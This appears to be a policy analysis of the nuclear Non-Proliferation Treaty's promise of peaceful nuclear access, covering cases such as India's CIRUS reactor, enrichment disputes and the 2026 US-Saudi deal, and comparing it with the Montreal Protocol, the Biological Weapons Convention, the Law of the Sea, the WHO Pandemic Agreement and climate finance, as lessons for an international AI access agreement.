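Countries without nuclear weapons cared enough about the promise to push for stronger wording. The first matching American and Soviet drafts, in August 1967, gave members a right to peaceful nuclear energy but did not require anyone to provide it. Mexico and others pressed for more, and the January 1968 draft required members to help if they were able. In May the drafters added equipment and materials to what members should exchange, along with the words about the needs of developing areas. Less than two weeks later, the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

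The promise may well have won some of those votes. But Argentina, Brazil and India, which had some of the most ambitious nuclear plans in the developing world, all abstained. India never joined the treaty. Argentina waited until 1995 and Brazil until 1998, by which time civilian governments had replaced military ones and the two countries were inspecting each other's nuclear sites. A country like Malawi could not have built nuclear weapons anyway, so its membership is weak evidence that access mattered.

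Outsiders could also buy much of the same technology. Article III required suppliers to insist on safeguards for whatever they exported, but the buyer did not have to be a member. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell reactors to Brazil, along with plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel). Both kinds of plant can make material for bombs. For a country with money and a willing supplier, the outside option (A in the joining condition) was close to what the bargain offered (B).

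Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a rival explanation for the treaty's reach in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union acted as a cartel, working together to coerce reluctant states because both had seen the spread of weapons disrupt their alliances. Coe and Vaynman found signs of this collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement. They also tested the theory with data on how the two powers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

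Their account still depends on the bargain. Coercion takes substantial resources, and in their theory the superpowers had enough only because most states complied voluntarily in return for what the treaty offered. If they are right, access had to keep the number of hard cases small enough for two great powers to deal with, but it did not have to win over the hardest ones. An AI agreement among the United States and its allies, such as O'Keefe's, would have no second great power putting pressure on its own partners.

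### How a research reactor became a bomb

In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor as development aid, and the two governments signed an agreement the next year. The United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. Neither promise was subject to international inspection, since the IAEA did not yet exist. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960.

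The CIRUS reactor was good for training physicists and making medical isotopes, but it was also well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Its natural uranium fuel was mostly uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. If the operators take the fuel out early, the plutonium is the kind weapon designers prefer. A reactor like this makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so CIRUS, at 40 megawatts, would make about 9 kilograms in 250 days at full power. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

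The plutonium is useless until someone separates it from the used fuel. India built its own plant for this beside the reactor and began running it in 1964, using a chemical process the United States had made public in the 1950s. By then India had all the main steps in one place. A government could have approved each step for civilian reasons, because Indian scientists also planned to use plutonium as fuel in future power reactors.

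In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material in an explosion. She replied that the question was hypothetical. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its word. Canada disagreed, but the 1956 agreement restricted the reactor's purpose without mentioning explosions. The NPT's ban on nuclear explosives would have covered the test whatever India called it, but India had not joined the treaty. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days and ended it in 1976. India ran the reactor without Canadian help until 2010.

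India had never accepted the limit, so the case isn't quite a failure of the nuclear bargain, although it is often described as one. Canada and the United States gave access first and asked for a vague promise in return. The case is better evidence of what happens when a supplier hands over a physical asset it cannot take back. India's nuclear scientists built a larger reactor of similar design themselves in the 1980s, so India could probably have built a bomb without Canada's gift, though later and at greater cost.

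### What civilian help did elsewhere

CIRUS shows that a recipient can misuse civilian help, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Fuhrmann looked for a general pattern in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and, in related work, assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them, especially if they also faced military threats.

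The pattern held even for help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or building power reactors. Trained people and working equipment make it easier for a country to build a bomb later, so its leaders may be more tempted to try. Fuhrmann therefore concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

In a guest post for the CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, Fuhrmann gives Iran as one example. From 1988 to 1992, it secretly experimented with separating plutonium, using fuel pellets it had irradiated in the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied while the Shah was in power. Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance*, also covers Soviet aid to Libya and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative.

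Other researchers think the kind of help matters more than the amount. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), counted only what he called sensitive assistance: help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He and other critics also replied directly to Fuhrmann in an exchange of letters, *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

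In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the aid the IAEA gives its members, which ranges from cancer treatment to uranium processing. They found a link between weapons programmes and aid for projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The IAEA, which was supposed to deliver the peaceful half of the bargain, provided and supervised this aid itself.

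In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons than countries without them. He accepts that an energy programme gives a country more technical skill, but he argues that it also draws the attention of foreign intelligence services and inspectors, so other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. A country that depends on imported fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions.

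South Korea in the 1970s fits Miller's argument well. Its government was exploring nuclear weapons and had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States and Canada threatened to withhold reactors and loans for South Korea's power programme, and South Korea cancelled the French purchase in early 1976. It valued the reactors more than the plant, and its suppliers could still refuse to deliver them.

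### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, including many for modest exchanges of scientists. Miller counted energy programmes, and a country can sign a dozen agreements without building a power reactor. The difference matters for cases like India, where the plutonium for the 1974 test came from CIRUS, a research reactor, rather than from power stations.

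Civilian help might also tempt more governments to start weapons programmes while outside pressure stops most of them from finishing. That would explain why the link looks weaker in studies of weapons acquisition, but it cannot settle the matter, because Fuhrmann found an effect on both starting and finishing.

A bigger problem is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann's own research shows that they help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with dangerous neighbours is a more attractive partner for a supplier, and it also has more reason to want a bomb. Such a country could receive help and later seek weapons even if the help made no difference. Fuhrmann accounted for military threats, but no data set records what a government was privately planning when it asked for a reactor.

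There are also very few cases. The National Security Archive counts five countries that developed nuclear weapons after the treaty opened for signature, so reclassifying two or three can change a statistical result. The headline claims also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one country in 50 seeks weapons if it gets no civilian help and one in 25 does if it gets help. Someone who agrees with Fuhrmann might emphasise that help doubles the risk, but 24 recipients in 25 would still never seek weapons, which is consistent with Miller's "rarely".

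Kroenig broadly agrees with Brown and Kaplow that help with the fuel cycle was much more dangerous than other nuclear help, which is probably the most useful result for anyone designing an access bargain. Nuclear suppliers could act on this because fuel-cycle plants are physically distinct from radiotherapy machines, but AI has no such clear line between more and less dangerous help. Miller's result supports regular deliveries, because a customer that still needs next year's fuel has a reason to listen to its supplier.

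### Whether the treaty restrained its members

Nearly every member of the NPT has kept to the limit, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty restrained anyone, because governments with no interest in nuclear weapons would be the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how likely it was to join the NPT, then compared members with similar states outside it. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

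This is the best statistical evidence that membership itself mattered. An obvious weakness is that a government planning a bomb might join every other treaty and avoid only this one, so its record on other treaties would be a poor guide to its intentions.

The number of states that built nuclear weapons also suggests that the treaty limited proliferation. Before the treaty, US intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to become nuclear-weapon states. Five states later did so: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Only North Korea belonged to the treaty during its weapons programme, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first test. South Africa gave up its weapons before joining in 1991. But the warning was only a forecast, and we can't know how many states would have built weapons without the treaty. The National Security Archive calls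 the size of the effect debatable, while Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the record as impressive "by historical standards".

Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and neither succeeded. Even failed breaches like these can do harm. Kaplow (2014) found that the regime's track record affects later compliance, because states that rely on one another's restraint watch whether others comply. Kaplow (2015) notes that punishment is nearly always at the punishing state's discretion, so some violators are punished and others escape. An AI agreement could have the same trouble if its members overlooked an early breach by a valuable chip customer.

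### What members received

Developing states have long complained that the promise of peaceful help fell short. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the most direct means of keeping that promise. In the early 2020s its fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year, or some €600,000 for each of about 150 countries and territories. That pays for useful things such as radiotherapy equipment and help with breeding better crops, but not for a nuclear industry. By comparison, Saudi Arabia's planned reactors under its new agreement with the United States are worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026).

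The IAEA pays for inspections mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, while its technical cooperation fund relies on voluntary contributions. Members are therefore obliged to fund enforcement of the limit but not the benefits. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly asked for dependable funding for technical cooperation and has objected to export controls that it thinks go beyond the treaty.

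Brown and Kaplow's finding makes it harder to answer the complaint simply by giving more aid, because larger grants for uranium processing would have been risky. But there is no similar evidence against cancer clinics or crop research. Developing states got too little of these safest benefits, and donors could have spent several times as much on them without bringing anyone closer to a bomb.

No member has left the treaty over its half-kept promise. Most members give up almost nothing by staying, so the half-kept promise was enough to keep them in. Their disappointment seems to do more harm when suppliers later ask for tighter limits, as they did after 1974.

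### Tightening outside the treaty

India's test alarmed the main exporters. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published common export rules in 1978. Canada and the United States soon went further and insisted on inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear programme, rather than just the items they sold. The group adopted that condition only in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. From then on, staying outside the treaty was a real disadvantage for a country that wanted reactors.

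Inspections grew stricter too. Under the original rules, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material a country had declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and look into signs of undeclared nuclear work. The Arms Control Association (2026) counts 144 states that have ratified an additional protocol. In 2011 the suppliers' group, which now has 48 members, made the protocol or a regional equivalent a condition for selling enrichment or reprocessing technology.

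None of this amended the NPT. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including every recognised nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's board, so passing one is almost impossible. Instead, the suppliers agreed among themselves on rules for what they would sell. This was faster than a treaty conference would have been, and it produced stricter terms. But the rules are not legally binding, and most recipient countries had no say in them. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, so a country can refuse it and remain an NPT member in good standing.

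Nuclear restrictions tightened despite the promise of access, but the promise affected how they tightened and made the new restrictions easier to undo.

### The quarrel over enrichment

Suppliers most wanted to withhold enrichment technology, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits easily. The same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and turning the first into the second takes relatively little further enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant removes 800 of the others, the remaining 200 atoms are 3.5 per cent uranium-235, which is about right for a power reactor. Removing another 165 raises the share to 20 per cent, and removing only 27 more leaves 7 atoms in 8, or nearly 90 per cent, which is weapons grade.

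Real plants lose some uranium-235 during enrichment, and the work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms. Even so, enriching uranium to between 3 and 5 per cent takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the Saudi deal, points out. A country with a civilian enrichment plant is therefore within reach of a bomb without having broken any rule.

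Article IV neither mentions enrichment nor excludes it, so it is unclear whether members have a right to an enrichment plant. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* notes a related gap in Article I, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make weapons but leaves unclear what counts as help. Teaching materials from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describe a permissive reading, in which a supplier may not deny technology until someone has clearly established that the recipient will use it for weapons. They also list three conditions for treating an activity as safe: it must be declared peaceful and involve no explosion, have a conceivable civilian use, and be open to international inspection. An inspected enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel meets all three.

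President George W. Bush tried to close the gap in 2004 by asking the main suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it, but the proposal failed to win agreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Obama administration instead sought restraint country by country, making some American nuclear agreements conditional on it. Countries that already enriched would have kept their plants under either approach, so others could fairly complain that the rule favored the countries that wrote it.

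Some governments tried offering countries a substitute for making their own nuclear fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes a revival of proposals for fuel assurances, which would guarantee a country's supply of reactor fuel. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for this purpose. The reserve is a sensible way to share nuclear fuel without sharing the means of producing it. But it addresses a supply problem, and most countries can already buy enriched uranium more cheaply than they could make it. It also doesn't meet the aims of a government that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep the option of building a bomb.

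### An exception for India

In September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the rule that buyers must put their whole nuclear programme under inspection. The George W. Bush administration had pushed for this. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors, shut the CIRUS reactor and keep up its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and some reactors outside inspection.

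The deal gave India, which had stayed out of the treaty and built a bomb, the trade that members had given up weapons to obtain. Supporters could say that it also brought more of India's reactors under inspection than before. In 1995, however, NPT members had agreed that new buyers should accept full inspection and that the treaty's own non-nuclear members should have preference in peaceful cooperation. The exemption conflicted with both principles. India could also import uranium for its power stations and use more of its own for weapons.

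The exception spread beyond India to Pakistan, which has also stayed outside the treaty. China went ahead with two more reactors there and said that an older agreement covered them. American officials had advertised a commercial reward, but the Arms Control Association notes that no US company has sold a reactor to India since 2008.

The exemption raised A in the joining condition. Every government could see that a country with a large enough market, or one that was a useful enough ally, might get the benefits of the bargain without accepting the limit. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would be similarly tempted to exempt India, whose engineers and customers other countries already want.

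### Two neighbours and two sets of terms

The United States has also negotiated over enrichment within the treaty, through 123 agreements, named after the section of US law that governs civil nuclear cooperation. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and American officials began to call such terms the "gold standard". Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet that standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

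Saudi Arabia refused those terms for more than a decade. It insisted on keeping the enrichment rights it sees in the NPT, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement under which they may, after a two-year joint study, agree in writing to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia to 5 per cent. After a further study, the level could rise to 20 per cent.

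| | India | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | 2008 | 2009 | 2026 |
| Member of the NPT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enrichment at home | Already had its own | Given up | Possible, if both governments agree after a study |
| Additional Protocol | A weaker version, signed later | Required | Not required |

The inspection terms are looser as well. The United States dropped its demand that Saudi Arabia adopt the Additional Protocol and negotiated a separate arrangement that covers only sites involved in the two countries' cooperation. Inspectors could visit those sites at 24 hours' notice. But according to the Arms Control Association, they would have no right to investigate suspected activity at undeclared sites elsewhere, which was one of the protocol's main purposes. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that his country would seek a nuclear bomb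 as soon as possible if Iran developed one.

The United States may have conceded less than it seems. The agreement does not oblige it to supply enrichment technology and excludes centrifuge designs from the exchange. Menton thinks the study may mostly postpone the question, because Saudi Arabia has no reactor yet and would find it cheaper to buy fuel. According to press reports, any enrichment plant might be a "black box", run by Americans without letting Saudi staff see the technology. This resembles structured access to an AI model, except that the equipment would be on Saudi soil, where a government that fell out with Washington could try to seize it.

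Defenders of the deal argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to a less careful partner. David Albright, an American expert on nuclear programmes, reportedly thinks that cooperation might be better than a Saudi project with Pakistan, though JINSA, a Washington think tank, considers that too optimistic. The partners people usually fear are Russia and China. Menton accepts that they compete for reactor sales and have historically asked for fewer assurances, but points out that neither has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology to its customers. The Arms Control Association adds that Russia prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of the reactor and would lose those sales if a customer made its own.

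The nuclear trade is relevant to the worry that competing AI suppliers will drop their conditions one after another. Nuclear suppliers competed hard to sell reactors but mostly held back from selling enrichment technology, partly because they had agreed to and partly because it was in their interest. The United States did the most to establish this rule and is now breaking with it in its deal with Saudi Arabia. Squassoni (2026) warns in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead* that this risks overturning 50 years of American policy. The US government expects to benefit from the deal, which the US Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promotes as a partnership worth many billions of dollars.

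Concessions of this kind also spread. The Emirates can ask to revise their agreement if a neighbour gets better terms from the United States, and an existing agreement with South Korea contains a route to limited enrichment. A right to ask for revision appeals to countries that sign early because it removes the fear of having settled for too little, but it also means that one lenient agreement can weaken several strict ones. AI suppliers that offer their first partners the same reassurance would take on the same risk.

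The Saudi agreement is likely to take effect soon. The White House submitted it to Congress in August 2026, and it enters into force after a review period unless Congress blocks it. Two Democratic senators expected a vote in early December on a resolution to block it, which was unlikely to pass while Republicans still controlled both chambers. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, though the incoming Democratic Congress could still make it hard to carry out. President Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, which would make access depend on something unrelated to nuclear safety.

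### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the main obstacle as a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

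Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of conferences deadlocking over a single regional issue. In 2015 the issue was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks blaming Iran gives too little weight to the serious shortcomings the draft already had.

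The failure did not release any country from the treaty, and delegates still expressed general support for it, including for peaceful uses under safeguards. But a country deciding what its right to peaceful technology is worth has reason to consider the Iranian dispute. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, which weakens Iran's claim to help under Article IV. Iran could reply that inspection had not protected its facilities from attack by two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty.

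BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that states increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, though each was supposed to depend on the others. Nuclear powers press for non-proliferation while putting off disarmament, and other members respond by defending their right to technology. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that members were still divided over both peaceful uses and weapons.

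## What other treaties that paid for participation show

The nuclear treaty is only one attempt to trade benefits for restraint, and nuclear technology is unusual in many ways. At least five other agreements have offered poorer countries benefits for taking part. The table has short answers to the same four questions about each.

| Agreement | What was promised | Limit or duty in return | Promise kept? | What happened to the limit |
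|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987; fund added in 1990) | Money and technology for replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer | A phase-out, with ten extra years for developing countries | Largely | Tightened several times |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Exchange of peaceful biological technology | A complete ban on biological weapons | Disputed | Ban unchanged, still no inspections |
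| Law of the Sea (1982) | Compulsory transfer of seabed mining technology | International control of seabed mining | No, dropped in 1994 | Loosened |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | A share of vaccines, drugs and tests | Rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Climate finance (2009) | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Action on emissions, which each country sets for itself | Two years late | Tightened, but weakly |

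The Montreal Protocol has by far the best record, and much of the reason seems to be what its donors paid for.

### Money for substitutes

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step of the reduction by ten years. China and India still had not joined by June 1990, when they sent delegates to the members' meeting in London as two of 42 non-member states, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

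At the 1990 London meeting on the Montreal Protocol, governments decided to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000 and to create a Multilateral Fund for poorer ones. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) contains a new preamble acknowledging that developing countries need special provision. Donors planned to give $160 million over the first three years, and up to $80 million more if other large countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

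The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a $2 million production line that works without CFCs, but would have spent $500,000 on new equipment anyway. The fund would pay the $1.5 million difference. This brings C, the cost of accepting the limit, close to zero in the joining condition, p(B − A) > C − S, so a government needs very little other reason to join.

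The Montreal Protocol's fund paid for countries such as China and India to switch to substitutes rather than supplying them with CFCs, and a factory that had switched no longer had any reason to want a looser limit. A tighter limit also meant more factories to convert, so recipients could expect more money from the fund. If frontier states offer frontier AI in exchange for support, the limit applies to the thing being offered, so tightening it leaves them less to offer.

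The sellers' interests differed too. DuPont, then the world's largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and stood to sell the replacements. A company that makes chips for frontier training has no such replacement to sell.

The ten-year delay let developing countries increase their use of the restricted chemicals, and Chinese and Indian production of CFCs grew during the 1990s. This was tolerable because ozone damage builds up tonne by tonne, so a few more years of modest use add only a little. A grace period for AI would be much riskier if a single training run could produce a catastrophic system.

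In Copenhagen in 1992, members of the Montreal Protocol brought forward the end of CFC use in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. The changes made there to existing limits took effect in September 1993 and were binding on every member, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Unlike ordinary amendments, they did not have to be ratified first. Under the rules agreed in London, such a change needs a two-thirds majority that includes most developing members and most of the others. Developing countries could therefore have blocked later changes, but in 2007 they agreed to give up HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes, ten years sooner than planned.

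HCFCs show a weakness of paying for substitutes. They damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, so the fund had to help some factories convert a second time. The next generation, HFCs, did not deplete the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. An AI system that looks like a safe substitute today could need its own limit later.

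Payment did not end cheating under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Without independent measurements of the air, the violation might have gone on much longer.

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the guidelines for transferring replacement technology. Affordable replacements and the trade restrictions on non-members also helped. The protocol may be a poor template for an AI agreement too, because industry could find substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and it is much less clear that this is true of frontier AI.

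### A promise of exchange that nobody defined

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a promise much like the one in the nuclear treaty. In Article X, members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. In return, all members, including the great powers, accept a complete ban on biological weapons, though the convention has no inspectors.

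Much of the equipment used in peaceful biology can also be used to make weapons. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. In 1985 supplier countries therefore formed the Australia Group, an informal group that coordinates its members' export controls (SIPRI 2025). Iran and other non-aligned countries argued that these controls broke the promise in Article X. Suppliers replied that the convention also forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, so they had to check what they sold and to whom.

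The text of Article X cannot settle this argument because, as SIPRI notes, it does not specify in detail what members owe one another, where the obligation ends or who should manage the transfers. Nobody could check whether an exchange was the "fullest possible" in the way an engineer could check whether a factory had stopped using CFCs.

The dispute continued in talks on a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001. Non-aligned countries had got Article X included in the mandate for the talks. They wanted a cooperation committee, and delegations disagreed about, among other things, whether it could prescribe new measures or judge how well members were keeping the promise. Most delegations accepted that export controls helped to prevent the spread of biological weapons, but some thought that members in good standing should not face them, or at least that suppliers should not design them alone.

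In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying that the inspections would do little to detect cheating and could expose defence work and trade secrets. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, later gave further reasons. In 2010 he complained that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which many Western delegates took as their model, had been "a second albatross around the neck" of the talks. Dando and Whitby (2025), who quote him, add that the situation inside the US administration was more complicated than its 2001 statement suggested.

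Article X therefore made the talks harder, but it probably did not cause their failure, because the country that ended them was a supplier with its own objections to inspection. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, doubts that a similar protocol would be the right answer now, although some treaty members still support the idea without question.

After 2001, Article X became one of the subjects members discussed most, though SIPRI says they mostly restate incompatible positions. The ban on weapons has not loosened, but whenever members discuss stronger enforcement, countries that believe they were denied promised technology can ask for progress on that complaint first. Countries would probably do the same under an AI treaty that promised "the fullest possible" access.

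### Mining technology that its owners would not share

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated minerals on the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. A company could mine them only under a contract with a new international authority, which would also limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would work on behalf of everyone.

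The Enterprise needed technology that only a few firms in rich countries were developing, so the convention required those firms to supply it. The original text, which the Philippine institute IMOA reproduces, obliged every applicant "without exception" to accept the rules on technology transfer. If the Enterprise could not buy what it needed on the open market, it could require a contractor to provide it on fair commercial terms. A developing country planning to mine a site reserved for the authority could get the same help.

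This arrangement put nearly all the burden on the states with mining technology. They would accept the limits on mining and also provide the technology, while most developing states gave up nothing they could have done on their own. The United States refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. American critics also feared that transfers would help adversaries, since some seabed technology is useful for hunting submarines.

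By late 1993, enough countries had ratified the convention for it to enter into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They faced the prospect of an authority with no technology and no rich members to pay for it. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted new terms in its *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, the authority could ask contractors to cooperate. According to UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer*, no transfers are compulsory any more.

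The same agreement replaced the limits on production with looser limits, and developing countries lost the promised technology. Most rich countries then joined, though the United States never did. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law rather than through the international authority.

A duty to share technology can survive when the recipient controls something the supplier needs. Stoll (1995), in *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement*, contrasts seabed mining with fishing. Under the same convention, a coastal state can let foreign boats fish in its waters and ask for fisheries technology in return, a link Stoll calls legitimate. A foreign fleet that refuses cannot fish there. In 1982, however, a mining company could refuse and wait, because nobody was yet mining the deep seabed commercially and its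 government could block the treaty. Most developing states that want frontier AI lack the coastal state's leverage, though a few have attractive sites for data centres.

### Virus samples for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement reverses the usual positions, because developing countries often have the first samples of a new virus and vaccine companies in richer countries need them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The new agreement would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and in return they would receive part of whatever companies made.

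Health ministers adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025. During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to provide WHO with 20 per cent of its production as it was made, with at least half of that share free and the rest at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. A fixed share had been one of developing countries' main requests, as the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) explains, and the last dispute before the text was finished was over technology transfer.

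Other promises in the text are much weaker. The version adopted by the World Health Assembly (2025) obliges members to support factories in developing countries, but only "as appropriate" and subject to their own laws, so it will be hard to show that anyone has broken such a promise.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is still not in force because governments left the details of the exchange to an annex they have not yet adopted. Countries must adopt the annex before they can sign the agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications to take effect (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). They missed the first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In mid-November they were still aiming for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize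 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

Much of the argument is about when a company's obligation begins. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would make a company owe benefits from the moment it got access. The European Union and other industrialised countries warned that such contracts could slow early research, burden small firms and encourage people to avoid the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that by September 2026, nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the next round was asking for contracts.

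Two designs are under discussion. Under the African countries' model, samples and raw data would stay with the countries or regions that supplied them, and a manufacturer would sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes to access. Buder points out that the two have much in common, including binding contracts and an identifier that would let WHO trace each sample.

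James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, thinks both sides are looking for leverage in the wrong place. He argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that companies can often get a pathogen from another source, so refusing them a sample may achieve nothing. Governments have much more leverage over manufacturers when they approve and buy the finished products, so Love would attach the obligations there. Pakistan rejects this view of samples. Its delegate argued in November that a sequence being available somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

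Love's objection applies equally to offers of AI models that have free equivalents. Governments also settled the principle first and left the exchange for later, so eighteen months after they celebrated the agreement, nobody owes anyone a vaccine under it. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, said that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who supply the samples.

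### The hundred billion dollars

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer countries. They tied the money to "meaningful mitigation actions", but no country had to accept a particular emissions ceiling to receive it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years.

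The OECD put the money at $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so rich countries kept the promise two years late. Whether they kept it at all depends on how the money is counted, because much of the public money came as loans that the recipients must repay. Oxfam valued the real support in 2022 at no more than $35 billion.

The donors had never agreed how much each of them owed, or exactly which loans and private investments would count, so when the total fell short, each could blame the others. The Multilateral Fund avoided most of these problems by basing contributions on the UN's scale and defining which costs it would cover.

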